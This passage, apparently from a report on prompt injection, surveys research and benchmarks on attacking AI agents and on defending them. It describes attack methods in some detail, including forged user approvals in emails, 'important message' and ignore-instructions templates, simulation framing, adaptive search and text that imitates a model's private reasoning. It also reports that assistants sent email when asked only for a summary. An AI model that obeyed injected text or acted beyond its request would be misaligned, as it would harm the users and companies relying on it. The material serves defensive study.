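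Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can prevent every attack of this kind without also blocking some genuine requests. For a payment to a new bank account, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether the payment is proper depends on facts outside the email, above all whether the supplier really has changed banks.
2. The workflow can check some facts. For the others, it has only what people have written to it.
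3. Whatever unchecked fact would make the payment proper, a thief can claim it in the same words an honest supplier would use.
4. An honest email and a fraudulent one can therefore leave the workflow with exactly the same information.
5. With the same information, the workflow must pay with the same probability in both cases.

Suppose the workflow pays with probability p whether the email is fraudulent or honest. It then wrongly pays on a fraudulent email with probability p and wrongly refuses an honest one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A rule never to accept new bank details by email sets p to 0, which stops every thief but also turns away every supplier whose details have really changed. Always accepting new details sets p to 1, which pays all those suppliers and every thief. Choosing at random only divides the errors between the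 two cases.

They also point out that an attacker can invent a reason for an agent to agree, even if the agent knows exactly who is asking and for what. Their example is an email that asks for a meeting to be confirmed because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A quick confirmation serves the user if that is true, but if the sender made it up, he has used the user's interests to get what he wanted. The agent has no evidence to tell which is the case.

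### What the experiments found

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how current models and filters handle false claims. They had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails, in which the two emails differed by a single clause. One version falsely stated that somebody had already authorised the recipient's email assistant to act, and the other made a neutral statement, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained the stock phrases of prompt injection.

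Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta trained to detect injections, first scored all 8,400 emails. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one, was 0.43 for Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2. Guessing would give 0.5. The test was very hard because the classifiers saw only the email, and the answer depended on what the user had authorised. The results are good evidence that such filters miss plausible lies, but they reveal little about how well the filters catch cruder attacks.

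They then gave the emails to two models, each acting as an email assistant: the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and SecAlign, the same model with further training to resist injection. In half of the tests, the user asked only for something like a summary of pending mail, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In the other half, the user asked it to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

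| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Replies allowed, either email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3–97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7–99.8% |

SecAlign, the model with extra safety training, did worse than Llama. The false claim made little difference, raising the rate by about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. Both models often replied to neutral emails when the user had asked only for a summary, so the main failure was going beyond the request, whether or not the email contained the false claim. The system prompt may have contributed, since it told the assistant to send mail directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training dealt with the wording of typical injections, or assumed a simpler setting in which no outside action is ever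 right. The test included only one model with such training, so it doesn't show that safety training generally backfires.

Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. But when the researchers asked for a summary with a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A company that used SecAlign's warnings to count attacks would miss nearly half of them.

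The last test used an attacker that could revise its emails. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the emails to an assistant that ran on the same model. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, and a judge gave it feedback after each failure. For each of 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised the assistant to send anything, the attacker had three runs of up to 15 tries each. It succeeded at least once in 145 scenarios (96.7%). The original emails, without revision, succeeded in one (0.67%).

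That comparison is between up to 45 attempts and a single one, but repetition explains only part of the gap, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's instructions recommended including a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. In its written reasoning, the assistant identified a plain claim of authority as an injection, but when the email quoted a forged message, the assistant attributed the permission to the user. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

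Emails that relied on persuasion without inventing approvals rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They worked in 79.0% of scenarios on the older GPT-5.2, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't treat that figure as firm because the attacker often broke its rules and invented an approval.

The models could have avoided every failure in these experiments, unlike the errors in the theorem, which even a perfect reader would have to accept. The user had asked them only to read mail, so declining to send any was always right and would not have interfered with the task. A careful reader would also have noticed that the words attributed to the user had arrived inside someone else's email.

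### How much the argument proves

The algebra is short and hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, the claim that an honest and a fraudulent case can look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved such pairs exist in every deployment. They predict that the pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

The theorem also doesn't measure how much harm remains. Suppose the company gets 200 emails a year announcing a new bank account, and one of them is a fraud. If the workflow accepts them all, the company loses $5,000 on the bracket invoice. If it rejects them all, 199 honest suppliers have to complain before they get paid. Both policies have a total error of 1 under the theorem, although they fail at very different rates and with different consequences.

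A better policy is for the clerk to phone each supplier on the number already in the company's records. At ten minutes a call, that takes about 33 hours a year. The honest and fraudulent cases then no longer look the same, so the theorem no longer applies to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and mention signed messages, questions to the user and checks against outside records as ways to resolve the ambiguity. But they reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. The check also has to use information from outside the message, because a phone number printed on a fraudulent invoice would connect the clerk to the thief.

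The strength of that reply depends on the job. To pay for brackets, the workflow needs the quantity ordered, the price, confirmation that the goods arrived and the account to use. The company has its own record of each, so it can require every payment to match those records and send the exceptions to the clerk. But when a general assistant reads all of an executive's mail and can reply, book travel and share files, almost any email could contain a new fact that would justify some action, and nobody can prepare a check for every one.

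Two of their other experiments, neither of which involved an attacker, suggest that narrower and clearer limits help. In the first, a colleague's email contained a permitted request and a forbidden one, to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden request in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. In the second, models that had already handled some legitimate requests were less likely to carry out an unauthorized one. The rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. However, an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could shape what the agent treats as normal.

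The same argument applies to people, who don't process text as tokens. A clerk who receives a well-written fraudulent email and can't verify it faces the same choice. So even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still make some of these errors.

### Whether training can make the remainder small

Since late 2025, OpenAI has doubted that prompt injection can be completely solved, while making stronger claims for training as a defense. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), about the company's web-browsing agent, compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult, according to the post, but OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk by finding new attacks and training against them.

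OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) took a position close to that of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. It states that recognising a well-developed attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds, and whose employer limits how much the worker can give away because it expects some customers to lie. OpenAI nevertheless expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person. Opinion outside the laboratories had changed little by June. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

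The best case for training came a month later. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose injections the company used to train GPT-5.6. The largest version, Sol, failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, and OpenAI reported no loss of ordinary ability. For an invoice workflow, though, the relevant attacks are indirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August update, in which 3.77% of indirect attempts succeeded against Sol, about 75 times its rate for direct attacks. The rates for two other versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI measured all these rates in its own test environments, and they aren't estimates of how often a real deployment will suffer a breach.

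The low rates are compatible with the December statement. A parameterised query works against every input, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a trained model's failure rate is measured against the attackers its developer has tried. OpenAI reported that the same automated attacker could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, so a stronger attacker may raise the rate for GPT-5.6. A company could still accept a rate of one in 27 if few people attack it and a successful attack does little damage. But the figure covers only malicious instructions planted in content, not how often the model would accept a plausible false statement that a supplier had changed banks.

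## Tests with fixed attacks on trained models and filters

The simplest way to measure how well training or a filter stops injections is to run a fixed set of payloads against every model and defence. Anyone can repeat such a test, but developers also have access to the payloads. Since 2025 the best models have resisted the standard payloads so reliably that the tests barely distinguish between them.

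### How AgentDojo works

Each AgentDojo case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal in one of four simulated settings: an office with mail, calendar and files, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency, or a bank. Each setting has its own invented data and between 11 and 28 tools. The software inserts the payload somewhere the agent will read during the task, such as the text of a bill. When the agent finishes, the benchmark checks the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, so it can record that an agent paid the bill and also sent money to the attacker.

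Each setting pairs every user task with every attacker's goal. The banking setting has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 of the 629 cases. Each case gets one attempt, so the attack success rate here is per attempt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations. It also describes a control in which the tester gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, to check whether the agent can carry it out at all.

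An incompetent agent can look secure if a test measures only how often attacks succeed. In the first tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, attacks on Command R+ succeeded in only 1% of cases, but the model also completed only 25% of ordinary tasks. GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks, and 47.7% of the attacks on it succeeded. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because they could carry out the attacker's instructions correctly.

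The wording of the payload made an even larger difference. That 47.7% came from a template that presents the attacker's goal as an important message from the user that the model must deal with first. With the same goals on the same model, a plain to-do note succeeded in 3.7% of cases and an order to ignore earlier instructions in 5.4%. GPT-4o would have looked fairly safe to a tester who tried only these two. The important-message template was about half as effective when it addressed the user or the model by the wrong name.

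### Saturation

The important-message template became the standard attack, but it no longer works well on the strongest models. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded in 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard templates on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate was 5.0%, for the important-message template on GPT-5.1, and the other eight combinations of template and model were below 2%. The important-message template did succeed in 20.6% of *AgentDyn*'s cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a 2025 model.

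Li and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models on these widely used templates. If so, the rates may be low partly because the models saw that particular wording in training. Low rates also make it difficult to test a separate defence, because a filter can't improve much on 0.3%. Researchers therefore often test defences on older or smaller models, and the results may not apply to the models that companies now use.

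### What each defence does to one invoice

Suppose a thief adds a paragraph to the $5,000 bracket invoice. The paragraph imitates a message from the clerk and tells the model to pay a new account before doing anything else.

**Spotlighting** marks untrusted text. In the version Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the harness puts special symbols before and after everything a tool returns, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between them. The invoice, including the thief's paragraph, reaches the model between these symbols. The model should still take the quantity and price from it and ignore the order to pay a new account, but spotlighting doesn't guarantee that it will.

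**The sandwich defence** repeats the user's request after each tool result. The model reads "process today's supplier invoices", then the invoice, then the request again, so the thief's paragraph is no longer the most recent instruction. Position matters, since payloads at the end of a tool's output worked best in AgentDojo, with success rates of up to 70% on GPT-4o. But the repeated request doesn't mention bank accounts, so it gives the model no particular reason to reject the new account.

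To give a model an **instruction hierarchy**, developers train it on examples of conflicting sources to follow the system prompt over a tool result. Here the system prompt permits payment only to the account on file, and the thief's paragraph arrives in a tool result, so the model should follow the system prompt. If the company had never written a rule about accounts, the hierarchy would have no such conflict to resolve.

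**StruQ**, short for structured queries, separates the input into a trusted request and outside data, then trains the model to respond only to the request. The clerk's task goes in the request, and the whole invoice goes in the data. During training, the model receives data that contains instructions and learns to give the answer it would have given without those instructions.

**SecAlign** trains a model on preferences between answers. For this invoice, the developer would show the model one response that pays the account on file and one that pays the thief, and training would make the first more likely relative to the second. Like StruQ, SecAlign makes the model much less likely to follow injected instructions but does not guarantee that it will ignore them.

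**A detector** is a separate model, often a small classifier, that reads the invoice before the main model does. If its score passes a threshold, the harness discards the invoice or stops the run, and the supplier goes unpaid until somebody notices. Other filters try to remove only the thief's paragraph and pass on the rest. When this works, the supplier can still be paid, but the filter has to locate exactly where the attack starts and ends.

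Early results showed these trade-offs. With the sandwich defence, GPT-4o completed 85.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 69.0%, perhaps because the repetition kept it focused on the task. But 27.8% of attacks still succeeded. A detector from the security firm ProtectAI cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but the agent completed only 21% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 50% without any defence.

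### When outside instructions are legitimate

AgentDojo is an easy test for some defences. Its documents rarely contain useful instructions, so a filter can remove every instruction with little loss of utility. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. The placement of the payload also sometimes makes it unclear whether it counts as an injection. For example, one task sends the agent to a colleague's personal website, where the payload is in the main text, which the colleague presumably wrote.

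Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to correct this. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. For instance, the agent can't complete a purchase unless it follows the checkout page's request to enter a one-time code from an email. On web pages, the payload appears in an advertisement, which an outsider could buy. Tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo.

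The table shows results for GPT-4o with the important-message template and one attempt per case. SecAlign is a separate model, so its row isn't directly comparable to the others.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwich | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
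| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI blocked nearly every attack, but they also prevented agents from doing nearly all of their work. They failed to distinguish legitimate requests, such as a checkout page asking for a code, from malicious ones, such as a thief asking for money. Prompt Guard 2 interfered little when there was no attack. When it detected one, it discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed, and it still missed many attacks. Four designs that restrict an agent's plan or tools also prevented most of the work, with GPT-4o completing only 0% to 30% of the tasks.

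SecAlign had the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. Llama 3.3 70B, the model it came from, completed only 10% of the tasks, and 11.9% of the attacks on it succeeded. SecAlign's attack success rate was still more than four times the 1.9% it had on AgentDojo. In the email experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, SecAlign sent unauthorised mail more often than plain Llama did. The same training can look good or bad depending on the test, so a company would be unwise to choose a model based on one test alone.

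AgentDyn probably overstates how much filters would disrupt some workflows. Every task in it depends on an outside instruction, whereas a workflow that only extracts totals from invoices could lose most outside instructions without much harm. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to ask, but the furniture company might prefer an agent that stops to ask.

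### Defences that raised the hijack rate

Zhu, Dong and colleagues reported in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (April 2026) that some defences made agents easier to hijack. They combined the 144 pairs of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo's banking environment with four kinds of fixed payload, which gave 576 cases. They ran nine open-weight models small enough for a company to host itself, and counted a hijack whenever the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. The six defences were spotlighting, the sandwich defence, a warning in the prompt, a keyword filter, paraphrasing the outside text, and a second model acting as judge.

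Without a defence, the payloads hijacked Qwen-2.5-14B in 97.4% of cases and Qwen-3-14B in 81.9%. All six defences raised both rates. On Qwen-3-14B, the sandwich defence raised the rate least, to 83.0%, and spotlighting raised it most, to 88.7%.

The sandwich defence's increase amounts to about 6 extra hijacks in 576 cases, which could easily be chance. Spotlighting's increase is about 39, which is harder to dismiss as chance. On Qwen-2.5-14B, a defence could hardly have raised the hijack rate further, and on a third model, Mistral-7B, every rate stayed above 99% with or without a defence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added text distracts the model, but they did not test that explanation separately.

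Among stronger models, the effect of a prompt-based defence depends on the model. In AgentDyn, spotlighting cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11.9% to 3.8% but raised it on Llama 3.3 70B from 11.9% to 14.9%. The sandwich defence helped GPT-4o and slightly hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because even a harmless-looking warning in the prompt can make attacks succeed more often, a company needs to test the defence on the model it uses, and again when the vendor replaces that model.

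### Defences in the wrong place

Many workflows pass text through several stages. One model might save a summary of the bracket invoice, and another might use the summary to prepare the payment. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) traced payloads through such a pipeline in March 2026, using five models and 950 runs. Each payload carried a unique code and was designed to make an agent email a report to the attacker. The test software recorded whether the code reached the first agent, entered shared memory, reached a second agent, and appeared in an outgoing message.

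They tested three defences separately and together: scanning text before an agent saved it to memory, using a second model to inspect outgoing tool queries, and spotlighting. The payloads were plain instructions, which they did not revise in response to the defences. On GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, the attacks still succeeded in every run against each defence and the combination when the payload arrived in a tool result or passed from one agent to another through memory.

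Wang and Zhang attribute this to each defence checking a different place from where the payload entered. The query inspector checked what the agent sent out, but the payload came in with a tool's reply. The memory filter checked what an agent saved during the session, so it would miss a false note already in memory when the session began. In the furniture company's workflow, a detector on incoming mail would likewise miss a payload in the shared payment policy.

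That explanation is incomplete. In one of the failed tests, the first agent saved the poisoned summary to memory, so the memory filter should have had a chance to catch it. The same filter stopped all 12 attacks in a small trial with PDF files. The defences were also lightweight versions of the published ones, the pipeline did only one kind of job, and each combination of model, channel and defence had only eight runs. Eight successful attacks out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 68%. This still shows that the defences were unreliable in that setup, but not that they always fail.

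A model's own resistance also varied by channel. Without any defence, DeepSeek Chat resisted all 24 attacks planted in memory beforehand but fell for all 8 that arrived in tool results. A company that tested only one of these channels would have misjudged the model's resistance on the other.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out the attack in 164 undefended runs. In the relay tests, their saved summaries never contained the code. But in a three-run trial where another model wrote the summary and Haiku only read it, Haiku sent the code to the attacker twice. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that a model may be much less resistant to an attack passed on in another model's summary than to one in an outside document.

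### False alarms

Even a detector in the right place can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 document in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 documents, it will catch 0.95 malicious ones on average and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. A flagged document therefore has only about a 0.1% chance of being malicious.

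In general, if m is the share of documents that are malicious, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest documents that it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

m·r / (m·r + (1 − m)·f)

Raising r from 95% to 100% would hardly help, because it would catch only one more attack in every two million documents and leave the number of false alarms unchanged. To get one false alarm for each true one, the company would need to cut f from 1% to about 0.001%. Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. By the rule of three, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 300,000 honest documents to support that figure.

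The detector would produce about 100 false alarms on the furniture company's 10,000 invoices, and there would be only about a one-in-ten chance that any of the invoices contained an attack. If the harness discards whatever the detector flags, about 100 legitimate invoices go unpaid. If it sends them to the clerk and each takes five minutes, checking them takes a little over eight hours, which is manageable. It is harder to keep the clerk attentive through a thousand false alarms before the first real attack.

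The same detector can be much more useful where attacks are more common. If 1 document in 100 is malicious, as might happen at a frequently attacked public address, about half the alarms are real. A company therefore needs to estimate its own attack rate to judge a detector, and it can't get that estimate from a benchmark in which half the documents are malicious.

False alarms are more likely in long tasks. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each honest document, an agent that reads 20 of them will get at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. An agent that stops at any alarm would abandon nearly a fifth of such tasks. This helps explain why detectors can do well on single documents and badly inside an agent.

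Zhu and colleagues proposed a detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of the document. On Qwen3-8B, it caught 97.4% of hijacked runs when set to allow false alarms on 5% of normal runs. If only 1 run in 100,000 is hijacked, that setting would produce about 5,000 false alarms for each true one. They trained and tested the detector on the same four kinds of payload, so its performance on new kinds is uncertain.

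### What a low score can and cannot show

AutoDojo allows a direct comparison of a defence's scores against fixed and revised payloads. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. For each attacker's goal, a separate model received the success rates of earlier payloads, guessed the type of defence, and wrote a new payload. It had six rounds and no access to the defended system's internals.

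On GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. The attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, which tries to remove only the injected text, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for ProtectAI's detector. PIGuard's zero correctly measured its response to one style of writing. PIGuard's rate rose less on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, from zero to 4.6%.

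How much the user leaves open also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the user specifies everything, names the action but leaves details such as the payee to a document, or tells the agent to do whatever a document requires. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of the most open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. After revision, the rate against PIGuard was 54.2% for the most open tasks and 17.3% for fully specified ones. The request "Process today's supplier invoices" leaves the amount and possibly the payee to the invoice. A clerk who instead wrote "do whatever the suppliers ask" would be setting the most open kind of task, and an average over all three kinds would understate the risk of that request.

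The number of cases in a benchmark can also give false confidence. If none of AgentDojo's original 629 cases succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the attack success rate. But those cases reuse one template and only 27 attacker goals, so they aren't 629 independent attacks. The bound applies to more cases of the same kind, not to a payload written in a different style or one that only alters a detail of the payment. In their documentation, Debenedetti and colleagues list testing a defence with only the default attacks as an unsuitable use of the benchmark.

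A low score is still useful, because many attackers copy published payloads, and a model that resists the standard ones will stop some of them. Memorised wording may also not fully explain the low rates for the newest models. When Li and colleagues wrote their own payloads to suit AgentDyn's scenarios, the success rate rose only to 2.1% on GPT-5-mini, 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1. They attribute this partly to the weakness of current attacks. Attackers who can keep revising their payloads may do considerably better.

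A high score is easier to interpret because it means the workflow fails against an attack that anyone can download. Fixed tests also detect changes well. If a company runs the same cases before and after an update, and successful attacks rise from 2 to 60, something has gone wrong, whatever the true risk was before. They are also cheap enough to repeat often. In 2024, a full run of AgentDojo's 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35.

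## Tests with attackers who adapt

A fixed test tries each payload once and records the result, whereas an adaptive attacker uses the result to write the next payload. In AutoDojo, an attacking model with six rounds of revision got 28% of its attacks past a filter that had stopped every fixed attack. Other researchers have run harsher tests, allowing hundreds of tries, giving the attacker more feedback and using far more capable models to write the payloads.

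### The loop and its four forms

In every adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes a payload, observes how the target responds, and revises. Suppose the thief who wants the $5,000 bracket payment pays for access to the model that the furniture company uses and builds a rough copy of the company's workflow. He sends the copy an email announcing a false change of bank account. The model leaves the payment for the clerk and explains why in its summary. He rewrites the email to address that objection, tries again, and keeps the most successful version so far. The company sees nothing until he sends it the final version.

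An attacker can revise his attack faster when he can see more of how the model responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, those who can see the probability the model gives to each possible output, and those who see only the finished text.

An attacker who has the model's weights can run a gradient search, which calculates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the chance of the desired output. This works very well on images, because a program can change a pixel slightly. Text changes only by whole tokens, so a calculated improvement often disappears when the program substitutes an actual token. One well-known method makes 512 trial queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend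 methods that work on the text directly.

An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning needs access only to the target's output. The model writes payloads, software scores the results, and training makes the successful kinds of payload more likely. This training takes a lot of compute, but the finished model can often attack new targets without further training.

Language models can also search for payloads without training. A model reads a list of earlier payloads with their results and proposes better ones. In newer versions, a team of agents does this and shares notes. People do much the same by hand. They are slow and expensive, but a skilled person may work out why a payload failed, which can't be learned from a score alone.

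### Twelve defences broken in October 2025

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, using whichever method seemed most likely to work against each. Two of the twelve were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

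Spotlighting and the sandwich defence let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but a language-model search raised the attack success rate to over 95% against both. The rate against Meta's version of SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and a trained attacker beat StruQ in every case tested. Attacks got past ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time. PIGuard was the best detector, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

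The MELON defence runs the model twice, and the second run replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results, since the second run didn't include the user's request. The search beat this defence 76% of the time without knowing that it existed, because some payloads happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker knew the design, it wrote payloads to work only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

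Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous conditions. They set no tight limit on computing power, and in attacks on detectors they gave the search the detector's confidence score after each try. They tested whether a defence could be broken but did not try to measure how much work it took. A company deciding whether to buy a filter would want to know both. Nasr and colleagues also note that a filter is easy to install and still stops unsophisticated attacks.

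More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online competition. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, but it shows that the search missed some working attacks.

The models behind these defences have improved a great deal since then. A trained attacker called RL-Hammer got payloads past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026). In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same method against two versions of GPT-5.6, and it never succeeded. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. The 90% figures are therefore a poor guide to current models, but they are still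 a good reason to distrust any defence tested only with fixed attacks.

### A public competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026 had a $40,000 prize fund and 464 participants, who attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. Overall, 3.2% of attacks succeeded, and success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

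The participants knew more than a real attacker would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text was inserted, and they knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

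An attack usually counted as successful only if it worked and stayed hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but only about half of those attempts also passed the check on its final reply. The 16% figure matters more for attacks that can be discovered afterwards and still succeed, such as a theft in which the money has already moved.

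Successes increased roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. The counts for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply, though, when somebody found a template that worked widely. The most successful template presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. With very small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

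### From one attempt to a campaign

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 10 attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to about 39% with 100 attempts and over 99% with 1,000. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, it is already 59% with 10 attempts. A rate that seems negligible for one invoice is therefore a much greater risk for a company that anyone can email, because an attacker can keep trying.

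However, real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The table compares its predictions with the results of three tests that report both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The number of attempts for the competition is an average because participants chose their own targets.

| Target and test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios actually broken |
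|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% | about 320 | 80% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's coding test | 0.56% | 200 | 68% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Yin and colleagues | 18.3% | 10 | 87% | 45% |

In all three tests the attacker broke about half as many scenarios as the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are harder to break than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in 5 of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 95. The average success rate is then 0.5%. From that average, the formula predicts that 100 attempts on each scenario would break 39% of them, but they would break only about 5%. A company can't tell from the average whether its workflow resembles one of the 95, and is safer than the average suggests, or one of the 5, which 100 attempts would almost certainly break.

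An attacker's fiftieth email should be better than his first, because he has seen the results of the previous 49. OpenAI measured this effect by giving a model a fixed number of queries against a target. The model succeeded on more test cases when it revised its attack after each query than when it made the same number of separate tries, and the advantage was greatest with large numbers of queries.

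Chance also affects whether a single payload works, because a model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked, those on Claude and GPT models succeeded again about half the time or somewhat more. A payload that fails once may therefore work when the attacker sends it again, so a tester who tries each payload only once will miss some that work.

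The formula is also misleading about what a company would notice, because k counts every attempt, including practice on other systems. The organisers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A thief who doesn't know which model the furniture company uses would therefore benefit from practising on the most resistant one he can rent. He might fail hundreds of times there without the company seeing it, and the first email he sends the company might then have an even chance of success.

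### Training an attacker against its target

OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its Atlas browser agent in December 2025. GPT-Red, the attacker it described in July 2026, learns by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train together. One round goes as follows:

1. The software chooses a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one email or one search result. It gives GPT-Red a goal, for instance to make the defender send a key to an outside address.
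2. GPT-Red writes a payload, tries it on the defender and revises it. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens.
3. It submits one final payload. Automatic checks reject the payload if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
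5. Training updates both, so the next round is harder for each.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. With several defenders that had different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one and adjust. Simple tricks dominated the early rounds, and more elaborate ones appeared later. In one of the elaborate ones, the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning, and the defender continues from it as if the reasoning were its own.

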